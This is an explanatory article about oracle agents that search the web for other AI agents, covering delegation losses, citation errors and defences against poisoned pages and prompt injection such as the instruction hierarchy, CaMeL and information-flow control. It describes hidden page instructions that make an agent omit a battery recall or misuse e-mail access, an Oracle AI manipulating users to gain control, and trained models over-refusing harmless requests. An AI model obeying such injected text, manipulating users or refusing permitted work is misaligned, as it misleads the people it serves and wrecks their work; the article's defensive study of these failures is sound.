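# Oracle agents: how AI systems bring in outside information, and the risks of trusting it

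## What an oracle agent is and how it brings in outside information

An oracle agent is an AI agent that looks things up for other agents. It receives a question, searches the web or a store of documents, reads some of the results, and sends back a report. The other agents then use the report to plan, calculate or write, usually without having seen the pages it is based on. Developers also use names such as "search agent", "executor" and "research sub-agent" for this role. The term "oracle" emphasizes that the other agents have to decide how far to trust the answers they receive.

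### What a language model holds from training

A language model is a program that continues text. Its developer trains it on a very large body of writing, adjusting billions of internal numbers (the parameters) until the program predicts each next piece of text well. In the process, the parameters come to store a good deal of factual information, but the model has no list of the documents that a given fact came from. The training text stops at some date, called the knowledge cutoff, so it leaves out later events. It also leaves out anything the developer never had, such as a company's internal records.

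*Lost in Delegation* (Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues, 2026) tested four models from 2025 on facts from before and after their training cutoffs. The questions covered the publication years of books, the ages of Nobel laureates, countries' economic growth rates and the launch years of products. Without outside help, the models averaged 53% on the older facts and 1% on the newer ones. With web search, the averages were 77% and 75%. Accuracy from memory was uneven even on the older facts. GPT-5, an OpenAI model, gave the right year for 93% of the older books but the right figure for only 38% of the older growth rates. Newer models have later cutoffs, but they still lack facts from after those dates.

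### Agents, tools and retrieval

A language model by itself only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, acts on that text. When the model's output requests a tool in an agreed format, giving the tool's name and inputs, the harness runs the tool and adds the result to the model's next input. This exchange is a tool call. The tool may be a calculator, a database, a web search or a program that sends e-mail. An agent is a language model that works towards a goal in several steps and can call tools. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025), an overview of the field, also treats memory and planning as main parts of an agent.

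Retrieval means finding documents outside the model and adding their text to its input. The model can then use that text in its answer, though its parameters don't change. The input also contains the user's question and the developer's instructions, and nothing guarantees that the model will treat a web page only as evidence rather than follow instructions written in it.

In a multi-agent system, several agents with separate roles exchange messages to complete one task. An orchestrator divides the task, assigns the parts to other agents and uses the reports they return. An agent that the orchestrator starts for one part is called a sub-agent, and oracles are often sub-agents. Developers usually split the work this way because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once (its context window), and its accuracy tends to fall as the text grows longer. An oracle can read thirty pages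 and return one paragraph, which leaves the orchestrator's context window nearly empty.

Delegating searches to a separate agent does not always improve results. Stojanovska and colleagues compared a single agent that did its own searches with an orchestrator that had to send each question to a search sub-agent running on the same model. Across 32 combinations of model, subject and period, the system with delegation did worse in 21 and better in 10. On facts from after the cutoff, it averaged 66%, compared with 75% for the single agent. Both systems used the same search tools, so the handovers between agents are a likely cause of the difference.

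### The word "oracle"

Alan Turing introduced the word "oracle" into the theory of computing in *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals* (1938). He supposed that a machine had some unexplained means of solving a class of mathematical problems, "a kind of oracle as it were", and said of its nature only that it "cannot be a machine". The machine that consults the oracle follows a fixed table of rules until it reaches one special internal configuration. It then sends the oracle a formula and continues in one of two ways, depending on the answer. The oracle is right by definition, but Turing proved that there are still problems that no machine with this help can solve.

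Later uses of the term "oracle" dropped the guarantee. On a blockchain, a ledger shared by many computers, an oracle is a service that supplies outside data, such as an exchange rate, to a program that cannot fetch it. In AI safety, an "Oracle AI" is a hypothetical and very capable system that only answers questions. *Oracle AI*, an entry on LessWrong, a discussion site where much of this debate took place, credits the name to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) concluded that such a system might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would remain potentially dangerous. One reason, according to *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017), is that most Oracles would have a motive to gain control over the world by manipulating users through their answers.

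That worry is about the aims of the system that answers. A searching oracle in a multi-agent system can work exactly as its developer intended and still pass on something false that it read, which is a more ordinary problem and closer to the blockchain case.

*Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Talebirad and Nadiri, 2023) defines an oracle agent as a stateless agent that exists mainly for other agents to use. It acts only on its current input and keeps no memory of earlier exchanges. The definition does not include searching. Its proposed jobs include criticising another agent's draft, summarising, and checking whether a sensitive action looks malicious. In a separate example, the paper pairs an agent that has memory with one that has internet access, and suggests that the pair would make fewer false statements. Both ideas are untested designs. A searching oracle combines the service role from the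 definition with the internet access from the example, and may or may not be stateless. If it is stateless, a false page found in one search cannot affect later answers, but the oracle also cannot remember which sites have misled it.

### One request, step by step

Suppose an electric bicycle manufacturer uses a battery that its supplier has sold in two versions, an older revision A and a newer revision B, and needs to find out whether the supplier has recalled revision B. Four agents share the job. The orchestrator divides the work, the oracle searches for the answer, a safety analyst works out what a recall would mean for bicycles in the warehouse and on the road, and a writer drafts the notice to dealers. Missing a real recall would leave dangerous batteries in use, while reporting one that never happened would stop sales and alarm customers for nothing.

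The orchestrator first writes a question for the oracle. In many designs the oracle sees nothing else, so details can be lost at this step. *AppSci-Bench* (2026) covers a system of this kind, in which an orchestrator has sub-agents write software. In 29 of 292 builds, the orchestrator had a needed detail but never passed it on. These failures were concentrated in compliance-review tasks, where the affected builds scored 0.18 on average and the others 0.44. *AOrchestra* (2026) tested how much to pass on, using 50 questions from GAIA, a test for general-purpose assistants. Sub-agents given a selection from the orchestrator's record scored higher than those given the whole record or only a bare instruction.

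The orchestrator can also add details that were not in the user's request. When a user asked Stojanovska and colleagues' system about *The Night We Met*, a 2026 novel, GPT-5 as orchestrator told its sub-agent to find the release year of a song with the same title. The sub-agent answered 2015, which was right for the song but wrong for the user's question. For books from before the cutoff, 93% of GPT-5's additions about the medium (novel, film, song) were right when it had to delegate; for newer books, 6% were. Such guesses do the most harm where outside information is most needed. But banning additions would also rule out helpful ones, such as the author's name that the orchestrator supplied from memory, which helped a sub-agent find the right book called *Sebring*. In the battery case, the orchestrator might leave out the revision letter or supply the wrong maker's name.

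Next, the oracle turns the request into search terms. It may waste searches by repeating them. In the same experiments, 9% of 5,577 pairs of successive searches were the same search with the words rearranged or replaced by synonyms, and each sub-agent had only two searches and three page visits. The choice of terms also affects which pages the oracle finds, so a query about battery fires and a query about safety certificates will bring up different pages about the same battery.

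The search engine then ranks the documents in its index. A web engine matches words and weighs signs of a site's reputation. A private document store often converts the query and every stored passage into lists of numbers, and returns the passages whose numbers are closest to the query's. Scores like these measure how well a page matches the query, so a false page can score well, especially if it repeats the wording of a likely question. The oracle usually receives a title, an address and a few lines from each result, and must use those to choose which results to open.

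In Stojanovska and colleagues' experiments, sites refused between 13% and 20% of page visits, depending on the arrangement, and the pages that did open arrived as shortened text. Harnesses cut other tool results too. *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window* (Sehgal, Panahandeh and Ezzati-Jivan, 2026) followed an agent that traces faults in computer systems and found that its harness had cut 3,827 of 11,189 tool results before they reached the model, even though the context window was almost empty. The harness cut the text at a fixed length, so anything near the end was lost. Within the cut results, one item of data reached the model in 4.7% of calls and another in 99.3%.

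The cut removes data, but it is less certain that it makes the answers worse. When Sehgal and colleagues reintroduced the cut in a controlled test, the agent still identified the source of the fault in all 15 runs because it could find the answer another way, though it made 28% more tool calls. They studied only one system and one model, and tracing faults is quite different from searching the web. A recall notice may well list the affected serial numbers at the end, where a cut could remove them, and the agent may have no other way to find them.

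The oracle picks out what is relevant to the request from the remaining text and restates it as a claim. This can easily lose dates, places and exceptions. For example, "The supplier recalled revision A in Canada" can turn into "the supplier recalled the battery". The oracle can also answer wrongly when the right passage is in its input. In one case, GPT-5 as orchestrator mistook *The Calamity Club*, another 2026 novel, for a film. Evidence of the correct book appeared three times in the sub-agent's search results, but the sub-agent guessed 1913, and the orchestrator adopted that answer.

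The report compresses the material once more. In the sub-agent design that *Context Cartography* (2026) examines, sub-agents return condensed results, the user cannot set how much they leave out, and no explicit mechanism merges several reports or removes duplicates. An empty report is perhaps the most misleading kind. Sehgal and colleagues found that 98 of 554 sub-agents passed on nothing, and in their system an empty report looked the same as a search that found nothing. This ambiguity is serious when checking for a recall, because "No recall found" may mean that the oracle searched the regulator's register and saw no entry, or that the register's website refused the connection.

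Finally, the other agents decide whether to use the report. One orchestrator rejected a sub-agent's correct date for a novel (2016) in favour of the date it misremembered (2022). Orchestrators rejected correct answers in well under 1% of cases. More often, in 6% to 9% of cases, they sent the same task out again although they already had the right answer.

Failures are harder to deal with when a sub-agent's report omits them. On items where a site had refused access, agents working alone answered 73% correctly, while systems with compulsory delegation answered 54% correctly. An agent that meets the refusal itself can try elsewhere, but an orchestrator may never learn of it. Stojanovska and colleagues tried instructing sub-agents to report every page they could not open. On recent growth rates, GPT-5's score under compulsory delegation rose from 35% to 44%, but the score of gpt-oss-120b, an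 open OpenAI model, fell from 73% to 64%.

### What the caller can see

*Computing with Agentic Oracles* (Wang, 2026) distinguishes agentic oracles from "stationary" ones. A stationary oracle draws its answer to a query *q* from a fixed probability distribution, so repeating the query does not change how likely each answer is. An agentic oracle can pursue a goal through steps of its own, has access to an environment such as files, databases or the web, or both. The query *q*, the oracle's hidden state *h* and the state of the environment *e* determine the probabilities of its possible internal transcripts. A transcript records the subqueries, tool calls, evaluations and revisions up to the point where the oracle stops. Each transcript yields a response *r* and a new hidden state, but the interface returns only *r* to the caller.

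Wang focuses mainly on cost. A caller that sees only the question and answer cannot tell a short lookup from a long and expensive search. It also cannot tell whether "no recall found" came from the official register or a forum post, which affects how far it should trust the answer. Under the definition, the web is part of *e*, and it changes, so even an oracle with no memory of its own can respond differently to an identical request.

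Commercial software works this way too. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, explains in its documentation for developers building agents with its tools that a sub-agent's intermediate tool calls and results stay inside the sub-agent, and only its final message returns to the agent that started it.

A designer can make the oracle's work partly visible by attaching provenance to its report, meaning a record of where a piece of information came from, who made it and when. Every message between agents in Talebirad and Nadiri's design already carries metadata such as the time and the sender, so provenance could be added there. But if the oracle writes the record, the caller has to rely on the oracle for that too. A log kept by the harness is firmer evidence of which pages the oracle opened, though not of whether it understood them. Handing over the full transcript would show more, but it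 would fill up the orchestrator's context window again.

How much this matters depends on how the answer is used. Wang distinguishes a wrong response, which usually requires only another query, from an action that makes the goal impossible to achieve. The manufacturer's agents can ask again while the recall report is only text inside the system, but a letter assuring dealers that the battery is safe is much harder to take back.

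### Three ways for the report to be wrong

Suppose the supplier has recalled revision B, but the oracle reports that it has not. The orchestrator receives the same short sentence whatever caused the error, even though different causes need different remedies.

It may be an honest mistake. The oracle might have opened a genuine notice that covers only revision A, or the harness might have cut off the page before the list of affected batteries. A more precise question, a complete copy of the page or a second search would probably fix it.

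An oracle can also be misled by a poisoned source, which is a document that someone planted or altered so that a model that retrieves it will treat something false as true. For example, someone with unsold stock might put up a page that imitates the regulator's and claim there that revision B passed inspection. Even if the oracle carries out every step of the request correctly and quotes the page word for word, its report will be false. Reading the page more carefully may not help if the imitation is good, so the oracle or its caller has to find out where the page came from or find evidence that does not depend on it.

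A page with a hidden instruction can mislead an oracle without making any false statement about the battery. It contains an instruction for AI systems to leave recalls out of their answers, perhaps in a form that human visitors would never notice. If the model obeys that text instead of reading it as data, this is prompt injection. The attacker has then changed the oracle's task, rather than only its evidence as a planted falsehood would, and the consequences can go beyond a wrong answer. An oracle with access to e-mail or company files might use them on the attacker's behalf, and if it copies the instruction into its report, the instruction reaches the orchestrator too. Researchers have extensively studied how often such attacks succeed against current defences.

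These failures can overlap, since one page can contain both a lie and an instruction. Distinguishing them is still useful because a defence against one can fail to stop another. A filter that removes every command from a page still lets through a lie stated as fact, and a rule that admits only official sites doesn't stop an oracle from misreading an official notice.

There are four main views on how the rest of the system should treat what the oracle sends back. The first is that a capable enough model can weigh what it reads and discard what is false or manipulative. The second is that the system should separate reading from deciding, so that the agent exposed to outside text cannot choose the system's actions. The third is that the system should weigh sources by their record, giving a register with years of accurate entries more influence than a page with no history. The fourth is that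 other agents should question the oracle by asking for its evidence and searching independently before anyone acts on its report.

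## The view that a capable model can judge sources for itself

On this view, a developer can give a capable model a search tool, let it read widely and leave it to decide what to believe. The argument is that judging a source is largely a matter of reading, because much of the evidence about a page is in its text and in the pages it refers to, and a capable model can read both.

A model may be asked whether the supplier recalled revision B of the battery. If the whole recall notice is in its input, the model can detect that the notice predates revision B and so cannot cover it. It can also look up the notice's reference number in the regulator's register. If a trade magazine and a forum post disagree, it can compare their authors and dates, and search again if that doesn't settle the matter. A fixed rule such as "accept only official sites" allows none of this, and it would reject the magazine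 article even if the magazine had reported the recall first.

Using one model to read sources and another to judge them can also hurt performance. In experiments by Stojanovska and colleagues, agents that did their own searches mostly outperformed systems that had to delegate them.

### From WebGPT to current research agents

In *WebGPT* (2021), Nakano, Hilton and colleagues at OpenAI built an early system of this kind by giving the language model GPT-3 a text-only web browser. At each step, the model received the question, part of the current page and a short summary of its progress. It then issued one command, such as to search, follow a link, scroll or quote a passage. The software saved each quoted passage with the page's title and domain name. After browsing, the model wrote its answer from the question and the saved passages.

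The model first learned to imitate about 6,000 demonstrations by people using the same browser. People also compared about 21,500 pairs of answers, and the researchers used most of these comparisons to train a second model to predict which answer a person would prefer. The best version of WebGPT wrote 64 answers to each question and kept the one the second model ranked highest. Raters preferred its answers to the demonstrators' answers 56% of the time. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, 75% of its answers were true, but only 54% were both true and informative.

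The quotations let raters check an answer without researching the subject themselves. The instructions asked for trustworthy references, but raters could tell whether a passage supported the answer much more easily than whether the passage was correct.

Newer systems divide the work among several agents. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes the Research feature of its Claude assistant as it stood in 2025. A lead agent, or orchestrator, plans the research and saves the plan outside its context window, because the harness cuts off anything beyond 200,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). It then starts sub-agents, typically three to five at once. It gives each one an objective, a format for its report, advice on tools and sources, and limits on what to cover. Anthropic added this detail after shorter instructions failed. In one case, the lead agent asked for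 research on the semiconductor shortage, and one sub-agent investigated the car industry's 2021 chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains.

The sub-agents begin with short, broad queries and narrow them as they learn what is available. After each set of results, a sub-agent writes out how good the results are and what is still missing, then chooses its next query. When it finishes, it reports to the lead agent, which combines the reports and decides whether it has enough information. If not, the lead agent can change its strategy or start more sub-agents. Its instructions suggest one agent and 3 to 10 tool calls for a simple fact, two to four sub-agents with 10 to 15 calls each for a comparison, and more than ten sub-agents for complex research. Without such guidelines, early versions sometimes started 50 sub-agents for a simple question or kept searching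 for sources that did not exist.

When the lead agent stops, a separate citation agent goes through the documents and the finished report to find passages to cite in support of each claim the lead agent has already made.

On Anthropic's internal test, Claude Opus 4 leading sub-agents that ran on the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 scored 90.2% higher than Opus 4 alone. Stojanovska and colleagues measured losses from delegation, but on different tasks. They asked for single facts and allowed each sub-agent only two searches, while Anthropic found the largest benefits on questions with many independent parts, such as naming the board members of every large technology company. The extra reading may also matter more than the division of labour. Anthropic's multi-agent systems used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, token use alone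 explained 80% of the variation in performance.

The design also weakens part of the case for this view, because only the sub-agents see the pages and the lead agent judges their reports. Human testers noticed that early versions of the sub-agents preferred content farms, which mass-produce pages to rank highly in search engines, to academic papers and specialists' blogs. Anthropic added advice on source quality to the instructions, which helped. The models could evidently choose better sources, but only after people had noticed the problem and told them what to look for.

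### How models learn to search

AI laboratories now use reinforcement learning to train models on the whole search process. The model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the results, and training makes the steps behind high-scoring attempts more likely. According to OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025), the company's research agent learned this way to plan a search, turn back when a line of enquiry failed and cite particular passages. Its success rate on expert-level tasks rose with the number of tool calls it could make. According to Google's *Build with Gemini Deep Research*, reinforcement learning over many search steps also taught its agent to read results, identify gaps in its knowledge and search again.

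Chen, Faria and colleagues published the model, software and training tasks described in *DR Tulu 2*, so their process is easier to follow. They started with collections of documents, such as company filings or scientific papers. A research agent explored each collection, wrote a question based on what it found, and wrote a verifier, a procedure for marking answers to that question. The software then predicted what a model in training would search for and downloaded suitable pages once, so that the model could practise on local copies. This reduced the cost of searches from $4,548 to $17.52.

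Training on the local copy raised average accuracy on the live web from 27.5% to 38.2%. Training on the live web itself gave 35.4%. After training on several subjects in sequence, the final model averaged 49.3% across ten tests, within a point of a general model nearly 100 times its size. Chen and colleagues also found that practising with a weaker search engine made the model search more persistently and answer more accurately later.

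This kind of training rewards finding what the documents contain. Since the agent writes each verifier from the same collection, an error in a document could become the "right" answer. The procedure does not obviously teach a model to reject a convincing but false page. OpenAI acknowledged a related weakness when it launched its agent, Deep Research, warning that it might struggle to tell authoritative information from rumours and often failed to convey how uncertain it was. The agent has improved since, and The Decoder's *OpenAI's Deep Research now runs on GPT-5.2* reports that it uses a newer model. In February 2026, OpenAI also began to let users restrict searches to sites they trust, so users can now do part of the judging themselves.

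### Deciding when enough has been found

An agent that can always search again needs some way to decide when to stop. Song (2025), in *Knowledge-Aware Iterative Retrieval for Multi-Agent Systems*, gives an explicit rule. The agent keeps two lists, *K* for what it knows and *R* for what it still requires. In the battery case, *R* might begin with whether the regulator has recorded a recall and whether that recall covers revision B. The agent writes each query from the two lists and a record of earlier queries, then uses the results to update both lists. It stops when

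*R* is empty, or Sufficiency ≥ *τ*,

where Sufficiency is a score for how well the collected material supports an answer and *τ* is a threshold that the designer sets.

To keep its input short, the agent also discards passages that don't match *K* closely enough. A false statement that enters *K* early could therefore make the agent more likely to keep pages that agree with it. Song's agent checks *K* against newly found documents, which reduces this danger but depends on the same model to detect the conflict.

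*Sufficient Context* (2024) puts the stopping question to a grading model directly: do these documents contain enough to infer the answer? Rashtchian and Juan (2026), in *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform’s Agentic RAG*, describe how Google built this check into a commercial system for searching company documents. (RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation, the usual name for answering from retrieved text.)

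In their example, a doctor asks about a patient's discharge medications, diet and allergic reactions. One agent plans which records to search, another rewrites the request as several short queries, and a third runs them. The first search finds the medications and diet but nothing about allergies. A "sufficient context agent" then compares the request with the retrieved passages and a rough draft of the answer. It reports that the allergy information is missing and suggests searching for "rashes" or "adverse events". The system repeats the search and the check until the check passes, then writes the final answer.

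Google tested the system on FramesQA, a set of 824 questions that require facts from several documents. It answered 90.1% correctly even when it had to choose among four document collections, three of them irrelevant. Rashtchian and Juan report that it scored up to 34% higher on tests of factual accuracy than standard retrieval, which searches once and then answers. The comparison covers the whole system, so the gain came from the planning and repeated searches as well as the check.

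Such a check would help with an ambiguous report of "no recall found". If the regulator's website had refused the connection, the missing register entry would count as a gap and prompt another search. But the check tests only whether the retrieved text answers the question, so a forged inspection certificate for revision B would pass.

### Ranking instructions by who gave them

A model that reads widely will also read instructions addressed to it. The main way to train models to handle these is the instruction hierarchy, which Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024). The developer's instructions rank highest, followed by the user's, then any in tool results such as web pages. OpenAI later ranked its own system-level instructions above those of outside developers, so the order is now system, developer, user, tool.

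*IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) defines a rule under which the model follows a lower-ranking instruction if it can do so without breaking a higher-ranking one, and ignores it otherwise. A user's request for an answer in Spanish is compatible with a developer's instruction to sell cars, so the model should obey both. Formally, let *B*₀ be the set of all possible responses and *C*ᵢ the set of responses that satisfy the instructions at level *i*, counting down from the highest. Then *B*ᵢ is the set of responses that belong to both *B*ᵢ₋₁ and *C*ᵢ, or *B*ᵢ₋₁ itself if there are none.

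Wallace and colleagues applied a stricter rule to web pages, under which a model should ignore every instruction it finds while browsing. They took existing examples of a model using search results and trained a second model to insert misleading instructions, such as a request to include a certain link. They then trained the first model to answer as it would have without the inserted text. In this sense, the model learns to treat tool results as data. If a recall notice tells owners to stop charging the battery, the oracle should report that advice as part of the notice, but if the page tells AI systems to leave out the recall, the oracle should carry on with its original task.

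OpenAI also includes the ranking in its published rules for model behaviour, and *Our approach to the Model Spec* calls it the chain of command. In *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, the blogger thezvi quotes an early version of the rules that classes tool outputs and file attachments as untrusted data by default and requires the model to treat any instructions in them "as information rather than instructions".

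The first trained model, a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, resisted attacks much better but sometimes refused harmless requests. A model can score well on such training without learning the ranking, for example by refusing whenever a password appears. Guo and colleagues designed their training to prevent this shortcut. Each task has a simple high-ranking rule, such as keeping a PIN secret, and a short program that checks whether the response obeys it. During training, an attacking model writes a conflicting message and revises it based on whether it worked. Other tasks are harmless but look forbidden, and refusing them counts as a failure.

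After this training, GPT-5-Mini obeyed the higher-ranking instruction in 94.1% of cases on average across 16 tests, up from 84.1%. Against people who adapted their attacks to the model, the figure rose from 63.8% to 88.2%. Scores in science and mathematics hardly changed, but the model won 66% of comparisons of general chat quality against an older OpenAI model, down from 71%.

*Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) creates training data from pairs of conflicting instructions for processing a text. A program carries out each instruction, which produces a preferred response and a rejected one for the model to learn from. Even if this training stopped every hidden instruction, it would not protect against a planted falsehood, because the hierarchy ranks only commands.

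### What retrieval adds to accuracy

The fairest baseline for a model with search is the same model without it. At launch, OpenAI's research agent scored 26.6% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, while the company's earlier o1 model scored 9.1%. But the agent ran on a newer model and could run programs, so search explains only part of the difference.

*HalluHard* (2026) makes the cleaner comparison. It measures how often models hallucinate (state things that are made up or unsupported) in multi-turn conversations about four subjects.

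| Hallucination rate (%) | Legal cases | Research questions | Medical guidelines | Coding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-thinking, no search | 33.5 | 75.3 | 74.0 | 32.2 | 53.8 |
| GPT-5.2-thinking, web search | 35.6 | 52.6 | 48.8 | 15.8 | 38.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, no search | 44.8 | 84.0 | 85.6 | 25.7 | 60.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, web search | 33.0 | 29.6 | 29.2 | 29.0 | 30.2 |

Search halved the average hallucination rate for Claude Opus 4.5 and cut it by more than a quarter for GPT-5.2-thinking. The improvement was greatest for research questions and medical guidelines, where both models did worst from memory. However, with search, GPT-5.2-thinking did slightly worse on legal cases and Claude Opus 4.5 did slightly worse on coding. Even with search, the models hallucinated roughly a third of their output on this deliberately hard test.

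### Whether citations match their sources

A fluent report with plenty of citations can still misstate its sources. Readers seldom open every link, and an orchestrator that receives only the finished report seldom does either.

*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested this on reports by 14 models. Software extracted each claim with its citation and fetched the cited page, and a judging model assessed whether the page was relevant and whether it supported the claim. For the leading commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and more than 80% of the pages were relevant, but the pages supported only 39% (GPT-5 Mini) to 77% (Claude Opus 4.5) of the claims.

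More searching made the citations worse. As the limit on tool calls rose from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. This is a problem for a view that recommends searching widely. The result is consistent with OpenAI's finding that more tool calls improve success on hard tasks, since an agent may need many searches to find the right answer and still lose track of which page each detail came from.

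The percentages depend heavily on the method. Onweller and colleagues counted a claim as unsupported even if the judge was only uncertain, and treated a citation at the end of a passage as covering all the uncited sentences before it. Other tests give higher figures. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites one benchmark on which citation accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI's research agent to 94% for Claude with search, and another on which the best system reached only 65% for citation quality. It also distinguishes citations that fail to support a claim from citations to pages that don't exist. A program can catch many of the nonexistent pages by trying the links, but checking whether a page supports a claim requires reading it.

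Defenders of the view can reply that most of these errors come from how the systems pass information along, and that developers can fix this. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) traced errors through three open research systems by comparing each agent's output with its input. Agents that summarised one document at a time were mostly reliable. In MS-Agent, only 0.9% of the sentences checked in these summaries contained a mistake, even though a small model wrote them. In Nvidia's AI-Q, 3.8% of the passages copied from single pages were faulty, but the figure was 62% for summaries of several pages and 71% for the research notes based on them.

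The orchestrator introduced 85% of the errors in AI-Q's final reports, although it ran on a stronger model than the agents that wrote the notes. About 30% of its errors were statements that its input didn't support. The rest were citation errors, such as a true statement with its source missing.

Hirsch and colleagues then tried two simple changes to AI-Q. One gave the orchestrator the original passages instead of the research notes, and the other told it not to use information without a citation. Each raised the share of claims with adequate citations from about 65% to 70%, and the reports were as good as before. The standard errors were about four points, so the size of that gain is uncertain. The first change also raised the share of accurate citations from 88% to 94%.

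For the battery manufacturer, this suggests that the oracle should send the relevant lines of the recall notice along with its conclusion, so that "revision A in Canada" is less likely to be shortened to "the battery". The reply gives less support to the larger claim that a model can settle disagreements by comparing sources. Comparison requires combining several documents, and most of the reading agents' mistakes in AI-Q appeared at that step. Those agents ran on a small model, and stronger models may do better, but accurate summaries of single pages are not enough to show that.

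## The view that reading should be kept apart from deciding

Training on the instruction hierarchy makes a model less likely to obey instructions in a web page, but some attacks still succeed. Some security researchers therefore assume that an attacker may take over any model that reads outside text, and they design the rest of the system so that a takeover would do little harm. In the battery manufacturer's system, the oracle could read any page on the web, but nothing on a page could make the system e-mail the dealers or open the company's files.

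The argument starts from the fact that a language model receives instructions and data as one sequence. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares prompt injection with an older attack in which a visitor types a database command into a web form. Developers can stop the older attack by sending the visitor's text to the database separately, in a form that the database never executes, but they can't separate text this way for a language model. David C concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete fix, and calls models "inherently confusable". He recommends ordinary software safeguards that limit what the system can do, and endorses the rule that when a model processes information from someone, its privileges drop to that person's. An unknown website has no right to e-mail the dealers,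 so a model that is reading the website shouldn't have it either.

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, state the principle more strictly. Once an agent has taken in untrusted input, that input must be unable to trigger any action that could harm the system or its surroundings. They doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees with current models. The software developer Simon Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, argues that a detector that catches 99% of attacks fails by the standards of security. That rate would be very good against random errors, but an attacker can keep trying until an attack gets through.

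### Willison's two models

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed an early design. A "privileged" model receives the user's request and can call tools, while a "quarantined" model reads outside text and has no tools. A controller sits between them. It is an ordinary program that stores the text and carries out the actions.

To check for a battery recall, the privileged model has the controller fetch the regulator's page and store it as VAR1. The controller returns only a confirmation that VAR1 exists. The privileged model then requests a summary of VAR1, so the controller passes the page to the quarantined model and stores its output as VAR2. Finally, the privileged model instructs the controller to display "Result of the recall search:" followed by VAR2. The controller fills in the summary on the user's screen, so the privileged model directs the whole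 search without receiving any text from the page or the summary.

This design splits the oracle's job between a privileged model, which decides what to fetch but never reads the results, and a quarantined model, which reads them but cannot fetch anything. Willison allows one exception. If the quarantined model has to choose from a fixed set of categories, the controller can check that its output is exactly one of them and pass it to the privileged model. The privileged model never sees any other output, because a summary of a malicious page can repeat the page's instructions.

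Willison himself called the solution "pretty bad". It makes assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use, and a single programming mistake that shows outside text to the privileged model removes the protection. The displayed text could also trick the user directly, for example into pasting private data into an attacker's website.

### CaMeL: planning before reading

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) describes a further weakness. In the paper's example, a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document and adds that Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The quarantined model has to extract the address, and a hidden instruction in the notes can make it return the attacker's address instead. The attacker hasn't added any action, but the document still goes to the wrong person.

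Their system, CaMeL, combines a fixed plan with a record of where each value came from. The privileged model sees the user's request and descriptions of the tools, and writes the whole plan as a program in a restricted version of Python. A simplified plan for the battery might look like this:

```
page = fetch_register_entry("revision B")
recalled = ask_reader("Does this entry recall revision B?",
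                      page, answer=yes_or_no)
if recalled:
    send_email(to=dealers, body=stop_sales_notice)
else:
    send_email(to=dealers, body=all_clear_notice)
```

CaMeL's interpreter then runs the program one step at a time. At the second step it calls the quarantined model, which reads the page and answers yes or no. The interpreter tags every value with its source and the people who may read it, and a value derived from other values inherits their tags. The answer in *recalled* therefore carries the register page's tag.

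Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against a security policy. The manufacturer's policy might allow e-mail only to addresses from its own dealer list. If a plan took an address from a web page, the interpreter would block the message or ask a person to approve it. This closes the gap in the Bob example, but only if someone has written a suitable policy.

CaMeL's plan exists before any outside text arrives, so the system can make only the tool calls in the plan, in the order and under the conditions the plan sets. Security researchers call this control-flow integrity. Outside text can affect which branch of the plan runs but cannot add one.

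### Tracking the flow of information

CaMeL's tags are a form of information-flow control, a technique much older than language models. *SPA* (2026) distinguishes the technique's two main uses. Confidentiality rules keep sensitive data from reaching people who have no right to it, and integrity rules keep untrustworthy data from influencing actions that need trustworthy inputs.

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe FIDES, a system from Microsoft that applies both kinds of rule. In the simplest version, data is either trusted (*T*) or untrusted (*U*). Writing ⊔ for combining two pieces of data,

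*T* ⊔ *T* = *T*, and *T* ⊔ *U* = *U* ⊔ *U* = *U*.

If any input is untrusted, the whole result is untrusted. For confidentiality, a label can list the people who may read a piece of information, and only people on both lists may read a result that combines two pieces. If the safety and purchasing departments may read a supplier's test report, and the safety and legal departments may read an injury claim, only the safety department may read a summary of the two.

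In FIDES, the planner chooses one action at a time instead of writing a complete plan in advance. FIDES also labels the planner's context window as trusted or untrusted. When a tool returns untrusted text, FIDES puts the text in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. The planner can open the variable, but doing so makes its context untrusted, and the policy blocks consequential actions from then on. A planner that had opened a web page about the battery could keep reading but could not send the notice to dealers.

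### What the oracle may return

In these designs, the form of the oracle's answer limits what the rest of the system may do with it.

A free-form summary gives people the most information, but the planner is not allowed to read it because it can contain any text. The system can still copy the summary into a document, which could let an attacker change what the document says. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of an assistant with a fixed plan to e-mail today's schedule to the user's boss. A malicious calendar entry could change the text of the message but not the recipient. A malicious page could likewise change the wording of a notice to dealers if the notice included the oracle's summary.

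The planner has to treat a quotation like any other free text. Software can check that the quoted words appear on the page, which stops the oracle from inventing a passage. But the attacker may have written the page, and an accurate quotation can carry a hidden instruction to the planner word for word.

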